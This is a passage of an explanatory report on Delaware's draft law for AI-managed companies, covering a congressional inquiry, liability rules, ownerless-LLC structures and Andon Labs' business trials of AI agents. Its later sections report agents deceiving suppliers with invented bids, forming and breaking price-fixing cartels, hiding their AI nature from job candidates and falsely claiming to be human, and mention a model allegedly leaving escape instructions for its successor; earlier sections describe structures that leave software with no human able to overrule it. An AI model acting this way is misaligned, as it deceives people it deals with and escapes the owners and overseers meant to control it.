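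The evidence about who wrote the bill points mainly to Zeberkiewicz. The June draft never mentions Norm Ai, and the Delaware AI Commission's *Subcommittees* page identifies none of the Sandbox Subcommittee's 15 members as working for the firm, though it gives no employer for several of them. Norm Ai could still have helped with the drafting, because Zeberkiewicz is not on the list either, and Patibanda-Sanchez had a separate group, whose membership is not public, working on possible structures.

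A specialist firm could properly help with the plan, since few state officials know how to build or supervise AI agents. Zeberkiewicz also works for a private firm whose clients might want AICs. But legislators need to know which clauses came from people who could profit from them. Comer has asked about industry's part in the plan, and Delaware could answer much of that question by publishing any written agreement with Norm Ai and any comments the firm made on the draft.

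## What did James Comer demand from Delaware?

Comer asked Governor Meyer for documents about the AIC plan, including details of safety assessments and of industry's involvement. His letter of 26 October 2026 reportedly gave Delaware until 9 November to respond. Meyer's office told the technology site Ars Technica that it was reviewing the letter, according to TechSpot. No other reaction is known, including from Patibanda-Sanchez or state legislators. Whether Delaware sent any documents by the deadline is unconfirmed.

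The House Oversight Committee announced the inquiry in a press release whose headline referred to "Potential for Harm" and "Lack of Transparency". Comer is mainly concerned that owners could escape responsibility for what their AI does, that AICs could protect powerful AI companies and their investors, and that hidden interests may be using state AI projects to shape regulation in their favour.

Delaware may have little to send Comer on safety. No firm has applied to the sandbox, so the state has had no particular AI agent to assess. It could still have studied how much damage an AIC might do and how often agents make serious mistakes. If officials have no such study, they proposed a liability shield without estimating the losses victims might have to bear because of it. The draft leaves its minimum capital figure blank, which suggests that nobody has finished that work.

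### Could owners escape responsibility?

The committee's press release mentions harm to "consumers, the public, and business partners". Business partners would face the most direct risk, but others, like the clinic patients in the earlier example, could suffer too.

Comer worries especially about reckless acts. The draft makes owners liable for fraud, willful lawbreaking and business outside the AIC's stated purpose, but it has no separate exception for recklessness by the agent. If the agent at Patchline, the fictional repair company owned by Mendwell, stopped testing its repairs because the tests used expensive computing power, and a hospital's booking system then failed, Patchline would owe the hospital compensation. But Mendwell could argue that it owed nothing if Patchline had enough capital and nobody at Mendwell knew or should have known about the missing tests. Comer's concern is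 well founded unless courts broadly interpret the owner's duty to top up the company's capital.

Andrew Baker, a law professor at UC Berkeley, told the Financial Times that the shield seemed excessively generous and the case for it was underdeveloped, according to TechSpot. His second criticism is stronger than his first, because an ordinary LLC's shield comes with fewer conditions. Zeberkiewicz's main justification is that the shield would encourage firms to join the trial, but that doesn't explain why the victims of an accident should bear the cost.

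Comer is asking whether the people who profit from an AIC would have to pay its victims. Delaware's best answer is the promoters' argument from July that an AIC would give victims somebody to sue, but that only helps them find the responsible company.

### Would AICs protect powerful AI companies?

Suppose an AI developer worth $100 billion had an agent that traded electricity and moved that business into an AIC holding $5 million. If the agent caused a $50 million loss, the shield might keep the victims from collecting the rest from the developer as the AIC's owner. They could still sue the developer for building a defective agent, but they would have to prove that the agent was defective.

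The developer could do much the same today with an ordinary subsidiary, which would face looser funding rules.

Investors would gain less than Comer's concern suggests. An AIC has exactly one owner, so outside investors could invest only in the company that owns it, and shareholders in an ordinary company are already protected from its debts. They would still benefit indirectly if a large loss stayed inside the AIC and did not reduce the parent company's value.

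There is little evidence that the biggest AI companies want this bill. No large AI developer is known to have asked Delaware for a new kind of company, and Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, opposes the plan. According to TechSpot, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in November 2025 that he wanted his company to be the first big one run by an AI, but that ambition concerns how OpenAI is managed.

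Delaware has not publicly addressed this concern. It could reply that the Sandbox Committee may reject a rich applicant whose AIC has little funding, or require a guarantee from the parent company. But the draft leaves both decisions to the committee, so Comer would have to trust officials he is already investigating.

### Are hidden interests shaping the plan?

Comer's third concern is regulatory capture, which happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that they serve the industry instead of the public.

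Norm Ai, the best-known outside interest, announced its partnership with the state, but the terms are not public.

The June draft does not obviously favour Norm Ai, which sells agents that supervise other agents. It lets owners decide how to monitor their agents, whereas a bill written for the company's benefit might have forced every AIC to buy a supervising agent. The Sandbox Committee could still require a particular kind of monitoring when it admits a firm, and the secretary of state, whose office is Norm Ai's partner, would chair the committee. Delaware could reduce the risk of favouritism by publishing the committee's conditions and barring anyone with a financial stake from helping to set them.

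The draft's exemption from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act would make such influence harder to detect. The exemption is not yet law, so people can still request correspondence about how the bill was written under the existing act, though officials could withhold some of it as confidential business information.

When Meyer launched the sandbox in July 2025, he promised to prioritise "transparency, public trust, and thoughtful oversight", according to Delaware News. Publishing that correspondence would be an easy way to keep the promise. It would also show whether Norm Ai proposed specific clauses or only explained how AI agents work, which matters more than whether the firm took part.

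### What can a House committee do about a state bill?

A U.S. House committee can request information, issue subpoenas, hold hearings and propose federal laws, but it cannot amend, delay or veto a state bill.

Comer's letter is a request that Delaware could legally decline. Such letters are common. The House Oversight Committee sent letters to the governors and health commissioners of at least seven states on a single day in September 2025. All seven governors were Democrats, like Meyer, so Delaware may see the inquiry as partly political, though its questions about safety and industry influence would still deserve answers.

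A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. In September 2026 the committee voted to recommend holding the investor Leon Black in contempt of Congress for defying two subpoenas, and the full House approved the resolution by unanimous consent. Contempt of Congress is a crime punishable by up to a year in jail, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute.

Enforcing a subpoena against a governor would be much harder, because states have their own constitutional authority and courts have rarely had to decide how far Congress's subpoena power over state officials extends. In 2016 Lamar Smith, the Republican who chaired the House science committee, subpoenaed the attorneys general of New York and Massachusetts over their investigations of the oil company ExxonMobil. Both refused to comply, and the House never held them in contempt.

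Norm Ai would be easier to subpoena than Delaware. As a private company, it could not claim a state's independence from Congress, and it presumably has copies of whatever it sent to Delaware. Comer could use a subpoena to learn much about industry influence without a constitutional dispute, but he is not known to have issued one to Norm Ai.

The committee could also invite Patibanda-Sanchez, Nay or Zeberkiewicz to a public hearing. In an earlier case, in September 2026, Comer challenged a District of Columbia plan to find vacant properties with cameras and AI, according to the House Oversight Committee. But Congress has direct authority over the District, which it does not have over Delaware.

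Courts let Congress demand information only for a purpose connected with its own work, such as considering a new law. Comer's warning that his inquiry could lead to federal legislation therefore helps to justify the inquiry, as well as putting pressure on Delaware.

Congress could not order Delaware's legislators to reject the bill, even by passing a new law. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from authorising sports betting, because Congress may not give orders to state legislatures. But Congress can regulate businesses that trade across state lines, and a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state one. Congress could, for example, require the owner of any AI-managed company to pay for harm to customers in other states. Delaware could still create AICs, but they would give their owners much less protection from liability.

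Such a law would need to pass the House and the Senate, and the president would normally have to sign it. Congress might prefer to wait for a final bill, because Delaware could still remove the clauses that worry Comer.

### What changes in January 2027?

Democrats won control of the House in the November elections, so Comer will lose the chair when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. According to Sprunt (2026), in *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records*, the incoming chair is Robert Garcia, a California Democrat.

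Garcia could continue the inquiry, narrow it or drop it. If Comer issued a subpoena before January, it would lapse with the old Congress, and Garcia would have to decide whether to issue a new one. The Delaware legislature does not expect to take up the bill until 2027, so Comer will probably lose his power to compel answers before anyone introduces it. Delaware could avoid his questions by waiting a few weeks, though there is no evidence that it is doing so on purpose.

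Garcia has other early priorities. On 18 November he released letters telling 13 allies of President Trump, including Donald Trump Jr. and Jared Kushner, to preserve their records for coming investigations. He may also be reluctant to investigate a governor from his own party.

Still, Democrats have shown that they want answers about AI. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that House Democrats sent the company 23 questions in August, including whether one of its models had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints. They also wanted the chief executives of AI companies to testify under oath, but only Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, could compel them to. From January, Republicans can keep writing to Meyer about Delaware, but they will likewise need support from the other party to force a reply.

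Garcia would have good reason to continue at least part of the inquiry. An AIC could harm people in any state, but only Delaware's voters can remove the legislators who would create it.

### How does Comer's objection differ from Suleyman's?

Comer objects mainly on grounds of accountability and influence, while Suleyman's wider writing suggests that he cares most about human control, so different changes to the bill would satisfy each of them.

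Delaware could meet most of Comer's concerns by making owners pay for all the harm their AICs cause, requiring them to buy insurance, and publishing its dealings with industry. These steps would do less to address Suleyman's criticism, because an AI agent would still run each company without routine human approval.

If Delaware instead kept the liability shield but required a person to approve every large contract and payment, Suleyman would have less reason to worry about control. But a contract that an owner approved in good faith could still go badly wrong and leave victims with unpaid claims, so Comer's concern would remain.

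The two objections overlap in practice, because stricter liability would also improve human control. An owner who could lose a fortune has a strong reason to watch the agent closely and make sure the off switch works. Stricter liability would help less with the very capable agents Suleyman fears, because an owner might be unable to stop one.

Comer's questions are also easier to settle than Suleyman's concern, because emails, contracts and earlier drafts could show within weeks who influenced the bill. Suleyman is largely predicting how more powerful agents will behave, which Delaware's files could not confirm or refute.

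## Could an AI already run a company under existing law?

Existing law already largely allows an AI to run a company. An ordinary Delaware LLC can act on an AI agent's decisions about prices, purchases and contracts, as long as a person or another company formally holds the power to manage the LLC. Delaware law does not clearly let the agent hold that power itself, and it makes a company with no owner hard to keep in existence, though probably not impossible.

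Two supporters, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, wrote in July that several states have no law that "clearly prevents" AI from running a company without a person in charge. They did not say that Delaware is one of those states, and a court can still reject an arrangement that no statute clearly forbids.

### Can an AI agent sit on a corporation's board?

An AI could not legally run a company in Delaware, because the state's *General Corporation Law* requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being. California and Nevada have the same rule, according to the legal blog post *Why Your Next Director Might Not Be An LLC*. Daeenabi argues in the Hastings Law Journal that corporations should be free to appoint AI directors, but legislatures would have to change the law first.

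However, a Delaware corporation's founding certificate can give the board's powers to some other "person or persons". In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, describes forming BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate said that it would have no board and that BA 230 LLC would manage it instead. Delaware's secretary of state accepted the filing.

That suggests a corporation can avoid the human-director rule by handing its management to an LLC, so the rules for LLCs matter more. But it doesn't prove a court would uphold the arrangement, and BA 230 Corporation still had a human behind it.

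### How far does an ordinary LLC get?

An LLC's members manage it unless their operating agreement appoints a manager. Under the Delaware Code, a manager must be a "person", a term that covers humans, companies, trusts, governments and "any other individual or entity". Software is not on the list, and the law treats it as property, so an AI agent probably cannot formally be a manager.

A manager may hand over all of its powers, even irrevocably, but the Delaware Code again refers to the recipients as "persons". This matters little in practice, because a manager can use software without making it a manager.

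Mendwell, the invented owner in the earlier examples, could put its repair service in an ordinary LLC and name itself as manager. The operating agreement could require Mendwell to carry out whatever its AI agent decides. The agent would then quote prices, accept orders and pay bills through accounts Mendwell had opened, and each decision would legally be Mendwell's. A court would have little reason to object, since the Delaware Code gives "maximum effect" to freedom of contract in LLCs.

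For a customer, this company would work much like an AIC. Supporters are right if they mean only that an AI agent can run a business day to day while somebody else owns it, but Delaware doesn't need a new law to allow that.

### Could the last human leave?

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued for more than a decade that an LLC can do without people altogether. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, proposed an LLC with no members as a legal home for software that earns and spends its own money. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the method in four steps:

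1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement that commits the LLC to do whatever a particular software system decides.
3. The founder transfers the software, and any equipment it needs, to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves, and the LLC has no members.

Bayern's example is a vending-machine business run by software, which could be quite simple. The software pays people to install and restock the machines, checks that they have done the work, and orders new stock. It has no legal personality, but nobody inside the company has the power to overrule it. Bayern suggests that the founder could hire a lawyer in advance to answer any lawsuits.

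### What does Delaware's 90-day rule do to the method?

A founder can't simply leave an AI running an LLC with no members. Under the Delaware Code, such a company dissolves unless a new member joins within 90 days "or such other period" as the operating agreement provides. If the founder of the vending company left on 1 March 2027 and the agreement kept the standard period, the company would need a new member by 30 May.

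A bolder founder might write a 100-year period into the agreement. The statute sets no maximum, and the founder could point to Delaware's policy on freedom of contract. But the exception prevents dissolution only if somebody eventually joins, and the agreement would need a specific rule for admitting them. Until then, a supplier could not be sure whether the company had dissolved in 2027. A judge might also decide that lawmakers meant to give a dead owner's family time to take over, not to let software run a business for a century.

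Some states leave less room for this argument. Under the *Dissolution* section of the North Carolina General Statutes, an LLC dissolves on its 90th day without members unless someone has joined, and the section doesn't mention a longer period. Wyoming's general LLC law also allows 90 days to name a new member, according to the Dilendorf Law Firm's *Forming and operating a Wyoming DAO LLC* (2021).

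Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt, and John Nay, who now runs Norm Ai, have argued that the law is already open to AI-run companies because an LLC can exist without owners. In a newspaper article, they gave the example of an LLC whose partners have all died. Under Delaware law, that example supports them only weakly, because somebody is supposed to replace the partners within a limited time.

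Legally dissolving the company would not switch off its software. The Delaware Code lets a member or manager ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an LLC, but this company would have neither. The vending machines could keep selling drinks until a creditor or the state noticed and found another way to stop them. The draft AIC law is clearer because it lets creditors and the attorney general go to the court themselves.

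### What if two companies own each other?

Bayern's other version avoids the 90-day rule. The founder creates two LLCs and binds both to follow the same software. The founder then makes each LLC a member of the other and leaves both. Delaware's definition of "person" includes an LLC, so one LLC can be a member of another. Each company still has one member, so the 90 days never begin.

LoPucki doubts that an LLC can survive without members but accepts that the pair would work, probably in nearly every state. Bayern also describes an LLC with 1,000 scattered members, in which any change needs 990 votes and 20 members have taken money to vote no. The LLC would still have members, but they could not realistically overrule the software.

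The main critic of the method is Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written about it in the Nevada Law Journal. According to Bayern, Scherer argues that an LLC without members is no longer an LLC, because some states define one as an organization of "one or more persons". Scherer also thinks courts would refuse to read the statutes in a way lawmakers plainly never intended.

Bayern replies that a definition cannot override the detailed rules on when a company dissolves, and that New York's rules allow a company to go without members for a time. Delaware's law partly supports both men. It defines an LLC as having "1 or more members", which fits Scherer's argument, but its 90-day rule also allows a temporary period without any.

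Scherer's argument from definition does not work against the pair, since each company has a member. He would have to rely on his broader point that judges would not tolerate the result. A Delaware judge might well call the pair a sham, but no Delaware court is known to have ruled on such an arrangement. In *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (Cambridge University Press, 2021), Bayern insisted that such structures already work, though he granted that everything in law is open to dispute.

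Few ordinary businesses would want to use the pair anyway. Mendwell's founders want the profits from their repair service and the power to replace a bad agent, but the method would require them to give up their ownership. It would appeal more to someone who wanted a project to continue without them, or who did not want to be found.

### Why does LoPucki think this is dangerous?

LoPucki expects companies controlled by software to do best in crime, because they are hard to catch and impossible to jail. If an operator ran copies in three countries, a court that shut down one would leave two running. A founder could also launch one through a shell company and then dissolve the shell, so investigators would have nobody to question.

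LoPucki also worries that states compete to sell company registrations. If one state banned such companies, they could register in another that wanted the fees, without moving their servers or staff. He therefore believes governments would have to end this competition to control these companies.

A bill in Argentina makes that prediction look more plausible. President Javier Milei has introduced legislation for a "non-human corporation" that would need no human shareholders, according to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins. It is unconfirmed whether Argentina's Congress has passed the bill.

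LoPucki counts a company as algorithmic only if its human creator can no longer change the software. An AIC does not meet that definition, because its member may change or replace the agent at any time. The AIC's public certificate also names its owner, information that most states do not collect when someone forms an ordinary company.

The competition could still affect Delaware's trial. Under the Delaware General Assembly draft, the Sandbox Committee may sign agreements that recognise entities from other jurisdictions as participants in Delaware. The clause does not require those entities to have a human owner or meet Delaware's funding rules. The General Assembly could add both conditions now, before any other jurisdiction has a company that could take part.

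### Is it better to give AI a legal form?

Gervais and Nay (2023) reached almost the opposite conclusion from LoPucki in *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law*, published in *Science*. They argued that the legal system may be more ready for AI agents than many people believe, and that putting an agent inside a legal entity would reduce bad behaviour because courts could act against the entity. They also proposed building law into agents and training other agents to check compliance, which is close to what Norm Ai now sells.

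Being able to sue a company helps victims only if the company has money or is backed by someone who does. Two LLCs that own each other could be sued, but they might have no money to pay the victim. Delaware's drafters seem to have seen this problem, because they require an AIC to have an owner and keep enough capital. That makes the bill much more cautious than existing law as Gervais and Nay read it, which might permit a company with no owner.

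Arbel and co-authors (2026) propose an "A-corp", which is closer to an AIC. Humans would own the A-corp and AIs would run it. They predict that the AIs would guard the company's computing power and share control only with AIs that had the same goals. The company would then behave consistently enough for the threat of lawsuits to influence it.

This theory is about future agents, and it doesn't fully fit an AIC because the member could quickly replace the agent. It might also worry Suleyman, who fears that AI will compete with people for computing power. An agent that guarded the company's servers to serve its own goals might be harder to switch off, even if it were easier to sue.

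### Who answers for an AI agent today?

A contract made by an AI program usually binds whoever uses the program. Delaware and nearly every other state have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. If Mendwell's agent orders $90,000 of server time on a supplier's website, Mendwell cannot cancel the order just because no human read it.

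The outcome is less clear when the agent exceeds its instructions. According to The Innovation Attorney, Delaware law binds a company to a contract only if whoever made the contract had actual or apparent authority. Actual authority comes from the company's documents, while apparent authority depends on what the company led the other side to believe. If Mendwell privately told its agent to spend no more than $10,000 but gave it an unrestricted account with the supplier, the supplier would have a strong case for payment, but a much weaker one if it knew about the limit.

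A business might try to avoid responsibility by blaming its AI, as Air Canada did after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about a discount for bereaved travellers. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered Air Canada to compensate the passenger. The decision doesn't bind American courts, but they would probably reject the same excuse.

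Someone who is harmed but has no contract with the business usually has to prove that the business was careless, for instance by giving the agent too much access or ignoring its mistakes. That can be difficult when the agent does something nobody expected.

If Mendwell's two founders ran the agent for profit without forming a company, the law would probably treat them as partners, and each could be personally liable for the whole $90,000. Forming an ordinary LLC would make the LLC responsible for the order and protect the founders' savings.

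Existing law assigns responsibility for an AI agent's acts, except when nobody can identify the operator or when an accident happens and nobody can prove carelessness.

### What would the Delaware bill add?

The bill would make clear that an AI agent may be a legal manager, but only of an AIC. The LLC Act allows only persons to be managers, which is why the Delaware General Assembly draft calls the agent a "person".

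| | Ordinary LLC that follows an AI agent | Two LLCs that own each other | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the legal manager? | A person or company | Each LLC manages the other | The AI agent |
| Does an outside person or company own it? | Yes | No | Yes, normally |
| Must a public filing name the owner? | No | No | Yes |
| Must it hold a minimum amount of money? | No | No | Yes |
| Is the arrangement valid in Delaware? | Almost certainly | Uncertain | Yes, if the bill passes |

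The AIC bill is a safer way for Delaware to provide legal certainty than adding AI agents to the LLC Act's definition of a manager. That change would take one sentence and would be enough if Delaware wanted only certainty, but it would let anyone appoint an AI manager, with no committee, capital requirement or end date.

Delaware's plan would also change who bears the risk, because it combines stricter funding rules with extra protection for owners and possible waivers of state rules. None of this is needed to let an AI agent manage a company, so lawmakers could allow AI managers and still reject the extra protection.

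The bill would leave the older methods alone, so a founder who wanted no human owner could still try Bayern's pair.

A version of the pair might even be possible under the bill. The draft bars one AIC from being the member of another, but it does not expressly stop an AIC from owning the LLC that owns it. After registering Patchline, Mendwell's founders could try to transfer their shares in Mendwell to Patchline and leave the business, so that Patchline owned the company that owns it. The state would still require living people to serve as the contact and the member's representative, but they might have no stake in the business.

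The Sandbox Administrator could probably end such a test for going beyond the approved application. It would be simpler for the General Assembly to require every AIC to have a human as its ultimate owner.

### Would other states recognise an AIC?

Wyoming has the best-known American law on companies managed partly by code. Since 2021, the state has let LLCs declare themselves decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), businesses whose members coordinate through programs on a blockchain. The Dilendorf Law Firm explains that Wyoming's ordinary LLC law still applies wherever the DAO rules do not replace it.

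Wyoming's original rules let a DAO choose to have an algorithm manage it. A 2022 amendment appears to have given management to the members, either alone or together with the code. If so, Wyoming has stepped back from the idea Delaware is now considering. The technology also differs. A DAO's code usually follows fixed rules its members can read in advance, while an AI agent makes judgments its owner may not be able to predict.

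Other states have moved to deny AI legal personhood. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, animals and natural features such as rivers. Utah barred its government bodies in 2024 from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. Neither state is known to have repealed its law.

These laws would probably not stop Idaho or Utah from recognising an AIC, because the legal person would be the company, not its agent. But a lawyer asking a court there to disregard an AIC could point out that the Delaware draft uses the word "person" for the agent.

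Ohio's House Bill 469, proposed in 2025, would conflict with Delaware's plan more directly. As introduced, it would deny AI legal personhood and bar AI systems from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. Its current status is unconfirmed, but if Ohio has not enacted it by the end of 2026, it will lapse with the current legislature.

Even if the Ohio bill passed, an Ohio court might still use Delaware law to decide who manages a Delaware company. On the University of Oxford's law blog, Bayern (2019) argued that this customary deference means autonomous companies could probably operate everywhere once a single state allowed them. The argument is strong for ordinary LLCs, which every state recognizes, but weaker for an AIC, because Ohio's legislature could expressly tell its courts not to defer.

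An AIC could also have trouble registering in other states. A company that regularly does business in another state usually has to register there, and the forms are for familiar types such as corporations and LLCs. Officials in Ohio or Utah might not know how to classify an AIC, or might refuse to register it until their own legislature acted. Two LLCs that owned each other would not have this problem, because their public filings would look like those of any other LLC.

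## How well do AI agents run businesses today?

AI agents can run an office vending machine at a profit, but the two best-known attempts at a larger business, a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, were still losing money in September 2026. In simulations, newer agents earn much more, and some lie to suppliers and fix prices. Supporters of Delaware's plan assume that agents are competent enough to be worth testing, while Suleyman fears that people will lose control of them. Both could be right, because an agent that is good at making money may still break the rules.

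Most of the public evidence comes from Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI models by putting them in charge of businesses. It has a team of eight, according to Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*. The company has published many of its agents' failures, which makes its reports fairly credible, but it also benefits from striking stories and has had a product to promote since September.

### How did the vending machines do?

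In spring 2025, Anthropic let its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the agent chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on the office chat system. Staff from Andon Labs restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without telling the agent, also acted as the wholesaler. The instructions Anthropic published leave the starting balance blank.

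The agent, which Anthropic nicknamed Claudius, lost money. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and sold metal cubes at a loss. When someone pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, it said it would end discount codes, but resumed them within days. At one point it claimed to be a human who would deliver orders in a blue blazer.

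For the second phase later in 2025, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and added machines in New York and London. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes much better results, with few loss-making weeks by the end. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and new procedures made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. It still needed a human for every purchase because Anthropic gave it no way to pay.

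Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent called Seymour Cash. In one message, Seymour Cash set a revenue target of $15,000, reported $2,649.20 so far, and miscalculated the remaining gap by about $64. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the boss approved requests to go easy on customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic attributes this to both agents running on the same model and so having many of the same blind spots. An AIC's owner who used a second agent to monitor the first should therefore run the two on different models.

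The two agents also came close to breaking a federal law. An engineer proposed a contract for a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and neither agent noticed that a 1958 act bans such deals. Another employee stopped the deal. Few human shopkeepers would have known about the law either. Claudius's offer to pay someone $10 an hour to guard the fridge is harder to excuse, since California's minimum wage is much higher.

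By August 2025, Andon Labs had put seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). By the end of that year, the best models could run one profitably, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), which relies on the company's own account.

These customers were mostly friendly. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal talked the agent running their machine into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). An AIC would deal with strangers who have a stronger motive to cheat it. A drained account could also weaken the owner's liability shield.

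### Can an agent run a shop with staff?

Andon Market is a much harder test. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna designed the brand and set the opening hours. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post under its own name, the agent describes ordering tinned seafood and changing work schedules without human approval, but asking for help at once when a checkout tool broke.

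Luna had made no profit by August. When the local news site SFGATE visited, it found no customers and fast-growing losses, according to a Slashdot headline in September.

The dismissal that made the shop famous needed a lot of human help. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and gave a worker only warnings and extra training for arriving late to 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to look up its own rules and reconsider. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation. Pirate Wires reported that Luna thought the dismissal was best handled in a conversation, so a human had to carry it out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

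Andon Labs, not Luna, legally employs the workers and guarantees their pay, which protects them from Luna's mistakes. Workers at an AIC would have no such guarantee unless the owner or the Sandbox Committee arranged one.

Luna's treatment of job candidates was more troubling than its patience with a late employee. According to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, Luna chose not to tell some candidates that it was an AI when it judged that knowing would make them less likely to take the job. The Delaware draft would not clearly prevent this, because its disclosure rules cover customers, not job candidates.

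The Stockholm café opened in mid-April 2026 under Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Mona had a budget of $21,000. In about its first four weeks, the café made $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. Mona arranged the electricity, got a permit for outdoor seating and advertised for staff, while people made the food and coffee.

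Mona set up the café well but ran it poorly day to day. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of workers and on some days failed to order bread in time for the sandwiches. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggesting that staff cook them in a high-speed oven until they warned that the eggs would probably explode. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the limited amount of text the model can process at once. When an old order drops out of that text, the model can no longer take it into account.

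One month of accounts is weak evidence against the café, since any new café spends heavily at the start. But both the café and the shop were still losing money in September, and Andon Labs pointed to high rents and wages. Neither trial included a comparable human-run business, so nobody can tell how much of the losses the agents caused. Luna's model was also no longer one of Anthropic's strongest by the summer.

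In June, Lukas Petersson said that agents were hiring staff, managing supplies and passing labour inspections without a human decision-maker, according to Fortune (2026). The dismissal two months later doesn't fit that description.

Other firms may soon add to the evidence. In September, Andon Labs opened Pion, the system behind its own shops, to outsiders on a waiting list. Pion users don't need Delaware to pass a new law before they start. *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that a person sets the strategy and a lead agent divides the work among other models with access to email, a phone, a browser and bank accounts. Andon Labs accepts that large numbers of unattended businesses would cause more accidents, and it wants strong automatic monitoring in place first.

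### What does Vending-Bench measure?

Vending-Bench is Andon Labs' simulation of a vending machine business. In the current version, an agent runs the machine for a simulated year and has to buy stock, set prices, pay daily fees and deal with late deliveries and dishonest suppliers, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Each agent starts with $500, and its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. TechFeed reports that a run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

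AI agents have improved quickly. When Andon Labs began building the first version in late 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.5 acted as if someone had hacked its bank account and tried to contact the FBI. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 was the first model to beat the human baseline. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 on the second version in early 2026, according to Futurism, and Claude Opus 5 set a record of $11,182 in July.

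That is an impressive return on $500, but a small income. A gain of $10,682 over a year is about $29 a day, or enough to pay one full-time worker $20 an hour for roughly 13 weeks. An agent that made the same gain in real life still could not support a shop like Andon Market.

The simulation also has no employees, landlord or passers-by. Nobody can get hurt, and a supplier who discovers a lie cannot sue. Scores therefore measure how well an agent keeps track of a long task, which Luna and Mona struggled to do, but they predict a real firm's profits poorly. They are more useful for showing what an agent will do when profit is its only instruction.

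### Do agents cheat to make money?

Some AI agents run businesses well in simulations. Opus 5 set its record while inventing bids from rival suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Few people would want a company to bluff like this automatically in every negotiation, even though a human buyer might do the same.

Agents behave worse when they compete. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. In July, Opus 5 faced OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and once the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, as Reece (2026) recounts from a TechCrunch article. TechFeed gives the final balances, and Vending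 Times counted the broken agreements:

| Model | Final balance | Agreements broken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About $7,400 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | About $7,000 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | About $3,200 | 1 |

The number of broken agreements is a poor measure of harm. Sol's customers paid a cent less because it broke its promise, and they would have done even better if the three had never discussed prices. In the real world, the agreement itself would be a crime, since American law bans competitors from fixing prices.

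Five days before these results became news, Anthropic announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings may be accurate, because a model can be honest in general tests and still deceive when a contest rewards deception. The Sandbox Committee should not rely on a developer's general safety scores. It could ask applicants to test their agent in a simulation of the business they plan to run.

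Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, shows that an agent may break a rule it has identified. In business simulations it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, according to NeuronFeed. With so few runs, a gap at least that wide would appear about 10% of the time even if both models were equally prone to collude. Fable 5's reasoning is stronger evidence. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then pursued it under the name of market stabilization. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) argues that models find excuses because they want the rewards of bad behaviour without thinking of themselves as bad.

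Fable 5's reasoning is also evidence against the hope of Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez that law can guide an agent that reads it.

Andon Labs reported in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels and deceived less than earlier models, but also earned less. If that trade-off holds in real markets, an owner who cares only about profit will prefer the less honest model. The Delaware draft would let the owner switch to it mid-test without asking the committee, so an AIC could behave well for a year and then start fixing prices after an update.

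Conduct improved with Opus 4.8 and slipped back with Fable 5, rather than simply worsening as models became more capable. This suggests that conduct depends heavily on training. The results give only mixed support to Suleyman's expectation that AI will become harder to control as it improves.

### Do agents know when a test is real?

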